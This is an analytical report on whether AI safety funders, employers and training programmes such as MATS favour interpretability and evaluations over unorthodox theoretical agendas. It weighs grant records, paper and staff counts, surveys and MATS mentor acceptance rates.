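These proportions reflect the preferences of safety funders only weakly, since most of the papers came from people without ties to them. The project searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for known safety organisations and funders, and confirmed a connection in only about 600. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had one, compared with 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available (16%) in 2026. The search will have missed some connections, but probably too few to change the conclusion. Many academics seem to have taken up interpretability without funding from safety charities.

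Open Philanthropy was still the charity acknowledged most often, in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund. Sorting those 120 papers by subject would test its preferences better than sorting all 2,328.

Conference papers are also a misleading guide to which agendas are unorthodox. Control has only nine conference papers, yet Coefficient Giving reports that two of its grantmakers recently recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research, which pioneered the agenda. Much safety research appears only as preprints, technical reports and forum posts, so conference counts will also undercount theorists who write mainly for forums.

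Preprint counts suggest that interpretability has grown at about the same rate as safety research overall. The 2005–2026 dataset contains 69 interpretability preprints from 2021 and 657 from 2025. A broader search for safety preprints returned 351 for 2021 and 3,813 for 2025. The interpretability count was equal to about 20% of the broader count in 2021 and 17% in 2025. These ratios are rough because the two searches used different terms, but they don't show one agenda crowding out the rest.

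### Where people work

Of the three counts, staff numbers are the most relevant to who gets to be a research lead. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that technical AI safety organisations had about 620 full-time-equivalent staff in September 2025. Its author found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites.

The entries for active organisations add up to about 122 people in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 11 in control and 8 in agent foundations, with another 210 in a miscellaneous category. Interpretability and evaluations together employed a little over a third of the total. The agent foundations count was low partly because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had left technical research for communications and policy in 2024.

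More than half of the interpretability staff worked at two companies, Anthropic (40) and Goodfire (29). Half of the evaluators worked for the British government. Much of the apparent bias towards these agendas therefore comes from company and government hiring, which charities would not directly affect by changing their grantmaking.

The estimates are rough. Each organisation has only one category, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers and all 15 at OpenAI count as working on language-model safety. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. A commenter who works on technical safety in academia argued that many researchers go uncounted because their groups don't call themselves AI safety organisations. The author agreed that the figure was the number of people at safety organisations.

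In 2025, Arb Research, which publishes an annual review of technical AI safety, counted people in the field by agenda instead of by employer, giving a range for most agendas. It estimated that 100 to 200 people worked on reverse-engineering neural networks, one branch of interpretability, and more than 100 on testing models' capabilities. By far the largest group was the more than 500 people at AI companies who worked "in some sense" on "iterative alignment", the repeated adjustment of a model's outputs after its initial training. That number is hard to reconcile with a total of 620 for the whole field, and the discrepancy depends mostly on whether training a commercial model to behave well counts as safety research.

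At the other end were programmes with hardly any staff. Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda had between one and ten people, as did work on "tiling agents", the study of how an AI could modify itself without losing its goals. The learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, had three people, although its funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and two British government bodies. It may have been so small because the grants were small or because few people have the mathematics to join, but we can't tell which from a staff count.

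Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry in its review. It tried to include early work that is hard to describe, but admitted that it mostly captured clear work on clear problems. This seriously limits what the review can show about conformity, because it is most likely to miss unorthodox leads who have no colleagues or publications.

### The AI companies' own research

AI companies employ many of the field's researchers but publish almost nothing about how they divide their safety budgets. The best available substitute is a count of their papers. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, read each paper's title and abstract, and assigned it to the one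 category that fitted best.

The largest category, with 31 papers, was improving the use of human feedback in training. Interpretability had 19, robustness 10 and safety evaluations 9. Two papers covered "safety by design", building systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs. One covered "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the result. None covered control or risks from interactions between AI systems.

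Delaney and colleagues also asked which work the companies had commercial reasons to do. Human feedback makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass the company, so its lead is unsurprising. They expected little growth in the companies' incentives to study model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and suggested that these areas might progress slowly without outside money.

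Commercial incentives could explain conformity even if reviewers judge unfamiliar ideas correctly. A company may understand an unorthodox programme and still decline to hire its lead because the results wouldn't improve a product. Company spending on interpretability may also give charities a good reason to spend little on it, since Delaney and colleagues advise funders to support work that companies aren't already doing.

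The forecast has held up poorly for model organisms, since Anthropic published several prominent studies of deceptive or misbehaving models between late 2024 and mid-2025. In 2025, Arb Research also listed all three companies among those working on control. An agenda with no company papers in mid-2024 was mainstream about a year later, so the 2024 count is more useful as history than as a description of what the companies want now.

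Counts of published papers may overstate interpretability's share of safety research. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability work is fairly harmless to publish, whereas some research on resisting attacks is safer to keep secret. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* objected more broadly that AI companies rarely share work that improves their best models, so their publications can't show what fraction of their effort goes to safety. The same problem arises within safety research whenever a method also improves the product.

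### Do funders favour interpretability and evaluations?

The answer differs for each agenda, and for each kind of funder.

| Agenda | Recorded grants, 2005 to mid-2026 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Staff, 2025 | Company papers, 2022 to mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $1M, far too low | 28% | 20% | 24% |
| Evaluations | $97M, mostly government | 2%, or 15% with red-teaming | 16% | 11% |
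| Training with human feedback and similar methods | None recorded | 20% | Over 500 at companies, on a broad definition | 39% |
| Control | At least $32M, mostly from before the agenda existed | 0.4% | 2% | 0% |
| Agent foundations | No reliable total | 1% | 1% | No such category |

Interpretability is popular with researchers, AI companies and investors. The grant records don't show that charities favour it, but they are too incomplete to rule this out. Someone who proposes an alternative may well find few colleagues and few jobs, but a preference among charities is not the obvious reason.

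The claim is better supported for evaluations. Governments have spent heavily on them, as expected, since their institutes were set up largely to test models. Open Philanthropy also spent heavily on them in 2024. The dataset has no grants for evaluations before that year, which suggests that funders created much of the demand for evaluators rather than just responding to many existing ones.

The claim leaves out training models with human feedback and similar methods, which is probably the agenda that employs the most people. This work hardly needs charitable support, because AI companies pay for it as part of building their products. If the concern is that researchers all converge on the same few agendas, this one should be listed first.

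Agent foundations is small by every measure, but in the 2005–2026 dataset it is one of the directions that received more grant money per paper than the field's average. This is evidence against the idea that funders are underfunding productive theorists, but it is weak, because the compiler found papers by searching for the agenda's name, which few theorists used in print before 2024. Theorists also publish less per person than people who run experiments, so papers per dollar is an unfair measure of their work.

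### Preference and supply

The main problem with all these totals, which better records would not solve, is that a low total can have several causes. The money an agenda receives from a funder is the number of applications multiplied by the acceptance rate and the average grant, so a low total can come from few applications, a low acceptance rate or small grants.

A published list of grants doesn't show how a funder treated each agenda, because the same list can result from different acceptance rates. Suppose a funder makes 40 grants for interpretability and 2 for agent foundations, all of the same size, and 400 people applied for interpretability. If 20 people applied for agent foundations, the funder accepted 10% of each group. If 80 applied, it accepted only 2.5% of the agent foundations applicants, and if 10 applied, it accepted 20%. Even the 2.5% rate could be fair if the agent foundations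 proposals were weaker.

Funders seldom publish how many applications they receive. An exception is the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, which received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for the first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of applications. The grants covered fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics, and innovation was one of the shortlisting criteria. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the project, partly to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading companies.

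When a funder asks for a wide range of alignment research, many people apply. This counts against the idea that theory gets little money only because nobody wants to do it. But the totals don't show how many of the 740 or so unsuccessful applicants had an unorthodox programme, or how many of those programmes were good.

Funders' preferences also affect which proposals they receive. Applicants offer what a call for proposals asks for, so a funder with strong preferences may receive few unorthodox applications to reject. In its $40 million call of 2025, Open Philanthropy told applicants who were considering several research areas to avoid three that faced a "high bar", and ideally to choose one of its favourite areas. Applicants who followed that advice will not appear in records of rejected unorthodox work.

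A call is better evidence of a funder's preferences than a list of grants, because the funder writes it before the applications arrive. Open Philanthropy's call had 21 areas and marked eight as favourites. Three had a high bar: more transparent model architectures, conceptual work on AI risk, and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. Many researchers with unorthodox leads would apply under the last two. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and that it wasn't a ranking of the most important research. It also thought that all existing approaches might be inadequate for superintelligence.

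This is fairly direct evidence for the conformity explanation, from the field's largest funder. It isn't decisive, because a funder that expected most moonshots to be weak would also set a high bar for them. Only one of the seven areas on model transparency was a favourite, and it asked for practical applications, so the funder did not prefer interpretability in general. In another area, the funder tried to steer people away from the most crowded part of this popular agenda by asking them to look beyond sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied tool for finding concepts inside a model.

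Coefficient Giving's preferences have since changed, or at least broadened. In 2026 it made its largest AI safety grant to date, which Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes as support for rigorous alignment research, both theoretical and empirical. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. $108 million is guaranteed, and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs.

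A single grant of that size could reverse any ranking of agendas by money, and it makes it hard to argue that large funders won't pay for theory. It is weaker evidence about how funders treat unknown leads, because Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at UK AISI and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the leaders of Timaeus, an established research group. Part of the money is for Resolution to regrant to outside alignment researchers, so a theorist whose work Coefficient Giving's staff can't assess may now find a reviewer who can, though that reviewer will also have a research agenda.

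## What funders, employers and researchers say

Interviewing funders and employers is a more direct way to learn whom they want than counting grants, although they may not act on what they say. MATS has run two rounds of such interviews, mainly to find out what kinds of researcher it should train.

### What MATS heard in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. It promised them anonymity, talked to each for between half an hour and two hours, and published a combined impression without counting who had said what. The project began as a check on the common claim that a lack of research leadership mainly held AI safety back. MATS concluded that the claim was only partly true, that it fitted mid-sized organisations best, and that even they often needed people skills more than ideas.

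Few organisations wanted Connectors, who come up with research agendas. Safety teams at AI companies wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, since their founders had usually supplied the agenda. Those with ten to thirty staff most needed Amplifiers to manage people. Academics valued Connectors more than the other groups did, but still mostly wanted Iterators.

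Most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of influential ideas. One interviewee, asked about hiring another "big ideas" person, said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people had ideas that weren't. This is the quality explanation, given by an employer. But MATS also heard that even some revered Connectors might not suit a particular organisation, because they could contribute only as far as its leaders endorsed their ideas. Such an employer would turn down a good lead if its leaders didn't endorse the agenda behind it.

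Funders of independent researchers told MATS there were plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals on a few existing directions, such as those in Open Philanthropy's calls or the agendas of MATS mentors, and fewer speculative new agendas. This is some of the clearest evidence for the conformity explanation, because the funders preferred certain subjects even though they saw no shortage of talent. It doesn't rule out the quality explanation, since a talented applicant can propose a weak agenda, and the funders may have called new agendas speculative because they had read many bad ones. MATS did not report how many funders held this view.

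A reader of the study reasonably objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A co-author said that many interviewees had asked for about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. An organisation that valued Connectors highly could give the same answer, because it already has an agenda and needs people to carry it out. Demand for new agendas would show up in new organisations, which MATS had deliberately said little about.

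The objection is much weaker against the funders' answer. A company needs only one chief executive, but a funder can support many agendas at once, just as an investor can back many companies. Organisational structure therefore can't explain why funders say they would rather not do so.

MATS saw far more aspiring Connectors applying to programmes like its own than employers wanted, and inferred that the field was attracting too many inexperienced ones. It therefore decided to favour Iterators, who were easier to identify, train and place in jobs. In a late 2025 comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that the share of fellows with a strong Connector disposition seemed to have fallen over the years, although their number had generally risen as the programme grew. He attributed the smaller share to a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas.

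A preference among funders and employers can spread to people who have never applied to them, because a training programme that wants its fellows to find work will sensibly train the people others want to hire. Interviewees in the same study thought that Connectors matured slowly, by arguing with many experts, and that the most reliable way to spot a good one was for several experts to talk with them over weeks. Hardly any selection process has the time or staff for this, so false rejections are likely even when the selectors have no bias against new ideas.

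### Will employers want Connectors later?

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and Teichman described the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. Technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but most interviewees expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over the everyday work of running experiments.

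Teichman added in a comment that AI companies were already looking for someone between a Connector and an Iterator, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste. A reader asked whether jobs for Connectors would ever appear and how well the 2024 findings had held up. Teichman said nobody had formally checked. His impression was that the three types were still useful but that the emphasis was shifting.

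An expectation like this is weak evidence about hiring. In 2024, interviewees made conflicting forecasts. An employer could also believe that Connectors are becoming more valuable and still hire only people who will extend its current agenda.

If the forecast is right, however, Connectors with AI agents to run experiments could need fewer staff, and so depend less on an employer or a large grant. Kidd has suggested that agents might also make Connectors' theoretical ideas easier to test. Funders would then have less reason to reject theory for providing too little feedback, and it would be easier to tell good agendas from bad ones.

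### Which senior people are missing

Employers often say they need "leads", by which most seem to mean people who can supervise, manage or work without help. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarised answers from 38 people running organisations that work on advanced AI. The hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field; the list did not include agenda-setters. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which reports Kidd's view and agrees with it, names research managers, executives, founders and communicators. It adds that a good research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher.

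BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes an ideal research lead, combining answers from several interviews, so no single employer may want exactly this person. The candidate asks questions that open up new directions, but is also a recognised expert with publications, collaborations and a strong professional network. Someone whose research programme has few followers and no journal willing to publish it could meet the first requirement and fail all the others.

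These answers make conformity a weaker explanation for the shortage that employers report. If an evaluations team can't grow because nobody has time to supervise new staff, a grant to a theorist with an unorthodox programme won't help it now, though it might years later, when the theorist has colleagues and can train others. Conformity may therefore keep new agendas out of the field without being the main reason employers can't find senior staff.

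### How scarce supervision leads to hiring by reference

According to MATS Research, the shortage of supervisors also affects how organisations hire. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, even if there is money for more. An organisation without spare supervisors therefore looks for people who need almost no supervision. Hiring someone who struggles would use up supervision time that is already short, so employers rely on the most informative evidence they can get, which is their own experience of working with the candidate or that of a trusted colleague. Ordinary academic references are of little use because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant.

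The shortage of supervision shuts out people without references. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10 of 100 applicants could work well with little help. An interview passes 80% of them and 20% of the other 90, so 8 of the 26 people who pass, or 31%, are suitable. A trusted colleague who had worked with all the applicants would endorse 80% of the suitable ones but only 2% of the rest, so about 82% of the endorsed applicants would be suitable.

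Let a good hire be worth 1 and a bad hire cost *c*, mostly in a supervisor's time. If a share *q* of a group is suitable, hiring from it is worthwhile on average when

*c* < *q* / (1 − *q*)

An employer gains by hiring from a group only if the loss from a bad hire is below that group's limit. The limit is 8/18, or about 0.44, for people who have only passed the interview and 8/1.8, or about 4.4, for endorsed people. When supervisors have time to spare and the loss is only 0.3, the employer gains by hiring from both groups. When supervisors are busy and the loss rises to 1, the employer gains only by hiring endorsed people, so an able applicant with no reference is turned down, although nothing about the applicant has changed.

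People outside the existing agendas would be at a disadvantage in this example, even though nobody objects to their ideas, because they are less likely to have a referee whom employers trust. Such references usually come from fellowships, but mostly for work on a mentor's agenda. Few people will have worked on an unorthodox programme with its would-be lead, and employers elsewhere in the field may not know those people or how high their standards are.

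Economists have studied this effect in ordinary job markets. In *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets*, Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson (2026) built a model in which referrals improve matches and raise productivity, but disadvantage job seekers who know few employed people. If people also tend to know others like themselves, whole groups can remain shut out. In an early draft, they also described a "lemons" effect, in which people who apply openly look worse because some of them have already been rejected elsewhere. The model isn't about research agendas, but the same reasoning should apply if researchers mostly know others who share their agenda. An employer might then wonder why a theorist with five years in the field has nobody to vouch for them.

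This disadvantage is limited, because a good reference covers research taste, speed, communication and independence, all of which a person can show on someone else's project. Somebody with an unorthodox programme could spend three months on a mentor's evaluations project and leave with a strong endorsement. The danger is that every later job offer will be for evaluations. But people with excellent references can get support for less fashionable work, as Resolution's founders did from Coefficient Giving.

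Neither round of MATS interviews compared unorthodox applicants with equally able people working on popular agendas. It is plausible that hiring by reference hurts unorthodox applicants, but this is inferred from how employers hire. MATS also stands to benefit from the finding that fellowships matter so much to employers, since it runs one and ended its report by asking for donations.

Teichman's interviewees suggested two remedies. One was a standard evaluation that every mentor would write at the end of a fellowship. This would help fellows whose mentors are little known, but not people whom no mentor accepts. The other was a four-week work trial, which would let organisations screen four or five times as many candidates but would reduce research output somewhat. The trial should help outsiders more, because it gives employers direct evidence about people without references. It would still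 be a poor test of an agenda, as some organisations found even three months too short to tell whether a researcher could work well without close supervision.

### Which agendas researchers think are promising

Funders and employers might simply share researchers' views. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. They were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical methods such as fine-tuning models and removing deception. They were less keen on having AI systems solve alignment, and least keen on theory.

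However, the same people generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI arrived, or that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues concluded that the field should pursue more neglected approaches. They suspected that researchers liked evaluations and interpretability because these offered quick, measurable and prestigious progress.

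The survey didn't test that suspicion, which the people running it had a reason to favour. They work for AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches and expected nearly all of them to fall into the unpopular theory category. They disclosed this interest and published the anonymised data. The sample was self-selected, since they recruited almost everyone through a post on the forum LessWrong and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 18% of respondents were leading or helping to lead an organisation, so most had little say over who gets hired.

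The two findings are compatible. A researcher can think that interpretability is the best agenda available and also that it will probably fail. They can also think that the field has gaps without thinking that any particular proposal would fill one. The answer about coverage counts against a strong form of the quality explanation, in which the field has already examined the plausible alternatives and rightly dropped them, because most of the researchers surveyed apparently didn't think this had happened.

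Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict what others would say. Respondents predicted the ranking of agendas accurately, but were much worse at predicting some other opinions, such as how soon the community expected AGI. If many researchers privately favoured theory but kept quiet because they thought everyone else disliked it, they would have rated theory higher than they predicted others would. The survey shows no sign of this, so the preference for evaluations and interpretability seems sincere, whatever caused it.

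A later survey found a similar preference for practical work, but its design makes it weak evidence about unorthodox programmes. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research for importance and tractability on a scale from 1 to 5, and the two averages were then multiplied. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Theory scored near the bottom, but the theory included was mostly traditional machine learning theory, such as why very large networks don't overfit, and not agent foundations.

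Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and some of the top scores came from just three or four people. The survey team had looked for participants mainly among people who had published key work in each area, and asked them to rate only subjects they knew. As a result, different people rated different areas, and each area's score came largely from its own specialists. The team also excluded 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings for importance or tractability, so an agenda with only a few researchers was very unlikely to receive a score.

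The definition of tractability also mattered, because respondents had to judge whether $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Alice failed to solve in Wentworth's story, averaged 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability, from eight ratings. These specialists agreed with Wentworth that the problem was important, but were much less sure that a medium-sized grant would lead to progress. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that their definitions could disadvantage long-term research, and listed eliciting latent knowledge among the problems that might need larger and longer programmes.

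### Does the field undervalue founders?

Someone who can't get hired as a Connector can still found an organisation. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that the field gives founders too little status and support. He wants AI safety to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years. He estimated that the number of working researchers was growing by 25% a year, which would produce only a sixfold increase over that period, while applications to MATS were growing much faster. He concluded that the field needed more organisations and training programmes to absorb people. He called his post a set of "hot takes" and noted his conflict of interest, since he helps to run a training programme.

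Kidd considered the objection that the field lacks good enough ideas to employ so many people. He replied that existing agendas, including control, interpretability and scalable oversight, could absorb many more people. If ideas were the bottleneck, he would use prizes, incubators for new agendas and programmes for neglected approaches to try many ideas, expecting a few large successes.

These are two separate arguments for founders, and only the second has much to do with unorthodox work. A founder who hires thirty people to do interpretability relieves the shortage of jobs and supervisors but adds no new agenda. One commenter objected on these grounds to Kidd's practical advice to join an incubator, circulate a pitch and ask for feedback. The commenter thought founders were most valuable when working on problems everyone else was neglecting, and feared that these steps would lead to "the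 5th evals company or the 4th interp lab".

Other critics doubted that more founders would help. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, one commenter wrote that a founder constantly has to make hard judgements with nobody to defer to, and often gets no clear feedback after a mistake. This commenter expected most attempts to found interpretability organisations to fail, and struggled to think of a successful organisation without a highly experienced co-founder. Another argued that an ordinary start-up eventually learns from its customers whether it is any good, whereas a safety non-profit learns mainly from funders, AI companies and local prestige. If so, founders would face the same pressure to conform as job applicants, and those who wanted to grow quickly would face more, because so few funders could pay for the growth.

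A commenter with experience of grantmaking at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that as a field grows and offers more money and status, more people learn to look like good candidates, which makes every signal of quality less reliable. Kidd answered that standards at MATS had risen with every cohort, and that its acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The commenter replied that one would expect the rate to fall if more people were trying to game the process. Kidd also cited rising mentor ratings and coding scores, but the commenter cared more about whether fellows understood the risks from AI and could judge which research mattered. A Connector needs that understanding and judgment more than the skills that coding tests measure.

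Coefficient Giving also wants more founders, though often for projects it has already chosen. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance and policy team, wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025) that funders received no promising applications for most of the activities they wanted to support. His team therefore sometimes designs a project, searches for a suitable founder and persuades them to take the money. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by May 2026 the team had shifted further towards this approach and had closed a call for proposals to free up staff time.

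The lack of good applications fits the quality explanation, but Muehlhauser was describing gaps that the funder itself had identified. His examples included information security, ways to verify international treaties, and policy work in neglected countries, but no new theory of alignment. His team gives the people it recruits some freedom by reshaping each project around the founder's strengths and strategic views, but this approach helps capable people without an agenda more than someone who already has an unorthodox one. A commenter who had worked on incubating organisations also doubted how well it would work, arguing that a vision is hard to pass on and that most people talented enough to carry it out are already busy with something as good.

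## Who is accepted as a mentor

Selection records show whom an organisation actually chose, and MATS has released detailed figures on how it picks mentors for its fellowship.

Becoming a mentor is a step towards leading a research programme, because it brings junior researchers to the mentor's agenda. MATS recruits the fellows and provides offices, housing and staff who help manage the research, so someone working alone on an agenda can direct a small team without an employer or a large grant. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) quotes Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the learning-theoretic agenda, as saying that an earlier cohort led to a researcher being hired to work on it. Arb Research counted only three people on that agenda in 2025, so one hire matters a great deal.

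Mentors in the winter 2023–24 cohort reported that their mentoring skills had improved by 18% on average. One expected to take two or three interns the next summer instead of one or two. But far fewer mentors than expected thought the programme had advanced their own agenda, and 95% said that an extra fellow would have taken time from their own projects.

Acceptance may also make an agenda easier to fund, since the funders whom MATS interviewed in 2024 wanted more proposals on its mentors' agendas.

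### How MATS chose its mentors

In 2022, Ryan Kidd picked mentors for the second MATS programme largely from people whose writing had influenced him or who worked in the same offices. He later said on the podcast Into AI Safety that this had come to seem like a very arbitrary way to steer the field. By winter 2023–24, MATS's executives were weighing six considerations, including "exploration value", which covered whether an agenda could lead to a new paradigm if the field turned out to need one.

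For winter 2024–25, MATS relied on outside advisors. It listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30, and got the 12 who were available. The 87 people who applied to be mentors asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have places for only 80.

The advisors rated applicants from 1 to 10, concentrating on those whose work they knew. They could also state how confident they were and how many fellows each applicant should have, and declare conflicts of interest. The median applicant had four reviews, and all but one had at least three. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of 7 or higher. It also took some applicants between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it suspected its advisors had biases. It made one exception for a late applicant who was very prominent in the field.

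Averaging ratings puts applicants at a disadvantage when their reviewers disagree. Suppose that four advisors rate a theorist, and the one who knows the subject best gives a 9. The other three must average at least 6.3 for the theorist to reach 7. If they each give a 4, the average is 5.25 and acceptance is at MATS's discretion. If they each give a 3, the average is 4.5 and the theorist is probably rejected. MATS tried to limit this problem by considering the advisors' confidence and, in certain neglected areas, paying special attention to specialists' ratings.

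But that helps only if there are enough specialists. Of the 12 advisors, most of whom named several fields, six worked on interpretability, six on control or red-teaming, and only one on agent foundations. So an applicant in agent foundations almost certainly had at least two reviewers who didn't work on the subject.

### Acceptance rates by track

MATS divided the applicants into five tracks. Its published counts, which leave out one of the 87 applicants, give the following acceptance rates.

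| Track | Advisors in the field | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 6 on control, 3 on oversight | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 5 | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance | 5 | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 3 | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 6 | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| All | 12 | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 |

Interpretability had the lowest acceptance rate even though half of the advisors worked on it, which suggests that reviewers did not simply favour their own popular agendas. MATS accepted six of the 15 applicants in agency, the track that includes agent foundations. At the overall acceptance rate, it would have accepted between six and seven.

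Interpretability's low acceptance rate may have been partly deliberate. More than a third of the fellows' talks in winter 2023–24 had been about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. Rocket and colleagues wrote afterwards that MATS intended to reduce that share at the next opportunity and increase evaluations, scalable oversight and control. Those three subjects had the highest acceptance rates a year later. If the plan was still in force, MATS was restraining one popular agenda in favour of other well-supported ones, which wouldn't have helped unorthodox applicants much. Alternatively, advisors may be stricter about work in their own field because they can see its flaws.

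Accepted interpretability mentors also received more fellows, about 2.6 each, compared with 1.7 for agency mentors. MATS had slightly more places per applicant in interpretability (18 places for 24 applicants, or 0.75) than in agency (10 for 15, or 0.67). This doesn't necessarily mean MATS favoured interpretability, since mentors could ask for fewer fellows than MATS was willing to give them.

### How much the rates can show

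With only 15 applicants, one decision noticeably changes the agency track's acceptance rate. If MATS had accepted one more agency mentor, the rate would have been 47%, above the overall rate, and with one fewer it would have been 33%. If each application had the same independent chance of success, six acceptances out of 15 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 64% for that chance. This rules out a process that rejects nearly every agency applicant, but a large penalty could easily go unnoticed.

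Even the result for interpretability is weak. If an applicant's track made no difference, a gap this large between interpretability and the other tracks would still appear by luck about one time in ten. The chance that at least one of the five tracks would stand out this much is higher still.

"Agency" is also a poor stand-in for unorthodox work. Besides agent foundations, it covers cooperative AI (how AI systems can cooperate with each other), value learning and shard theory, which describes an AI's values as many small drives that different situations activate. Some of this work had more support than agent foundations, at least among the advisors, two of whom worked on cooperative AI. The track's average acceptance rate could hide a severe penalty for agent foundations. For example, if five of the 15 applicants worked on agent foundations, MATS could have accepted one of them (20%) and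 five of the other ten (50%), or three of them (60%) and three of the other ten (30%). Both cases give the published 40%.

More importantly, these are raw acceptance rates, and nobody outside MATS knows how good the applicants in each track were. The rates could also look normal even if the advisors were biased, because the advisors might have marked theorists down and MATS might then have accepted several of them from the band between 5 and 7. MATS has not published average ratings by track or the number of mentors who came from that band, both of which would help settle this.

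In January 2026, Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that the advisors had tended to rate governance researchers low, even though many advisors worked on governance themselves. He thought governance research might be harder to do well because it is harder to see what to do, but he acknowledged that people with their own governance agendas disagree. A defender of the quality explanation would accept his account, but theorists could complain that advisors find their work hard to act on for the same reason, and that this doesn't make it bad.

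The rates also leave out everyone who never applied. MATS held its first open call for mentors for the summer 2026 programme. Before that it solicited applications, and theorists with few connections were less likely to hear about it. Others may have assumed that MATS wouldn't want their research, or may not have had time to supervise anyone. If the least connected theorists didn't apply, the acceptance rate for agency describes people who already had some standing in the field.

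### Who checks the advisors?

MATS calls its system a "chain of trust". MATS chooses advisors, who choose mentors, who choose fellows, who often choose their own projects, and MATS staff oversee each stage. The system is meant to produce sensible decisions even where the staff aren't experts, so a great deal depends on which advisors MATS chooses.

When MATS first described the process, it didn't name the advisors. A commenter objected that it was nearly impossible to audit a chain of trust from facts such as how many advisors worked at AI companies or were interested in control. MATS replied that it had promised the advisors confidentiality so that, as in anonymous peer review, they could give frank ratings without fearing reprisals. The commenter answered that anonymous peer review is a fairly recent invention without a great record, and suggested letting advisors choose to be named, as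 the Survival and Flourishing Fund does.

MATS later named 10 of the 12 advisors, and the other two asked to remain anonymous. The list includes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. It also includes Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, two well-known interpretability researchers who have both been MATS mentors. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves.

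The advisors' names let outsiders judge the panel's expertise and see whose views are missing. They don't show who rated whom, or whether a specialist was overruled. MATS also hasn't published a test of whether the advisors' ratings predict how well mentors do. Its analysis of fellows gives some reason for caution about selection in general, since fellows' application features explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of them, depending on the cohort.

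Another concern is how closely the panel resembles the field's main funder, Coefficient Giving. Kidd told Into AI Safety that from the beginning he had tried to work out how Coefficient Giving made its funding decisions, and to build a better version of the same process. He recruited the sort of experts the funder would consult. The interviewer suggested that choosing mentors to suit a funder could be a red flag, but Kidd rejected that description. He said Coefficient Giving's staff had discussed research directions with MATS in the early days, but for at least two and a half years the funder had trusted MATS to choose without consulting it. Some other funders had been more particular about what they would support.

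Even with that independence, a good theorist whom the shared experts underrate may get neither fellows from MATS nor a grant from Coefficient Giving. Kidd also said that smaller funders who look for gaps left by Coefficient Giving find very little worth funding. This is evidence for the quality explanation if the shared experts are right, but much weaker evidence if those funders rely on the same experts.

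### The 2025 and 2026 cohorts

Competition to become a mentor has increased sharply.

| Cohort | Applicants | Mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 87 | 38 | 77 |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | 57 | 98 |
| Summer 2026 | 275 | 100 | 120 |

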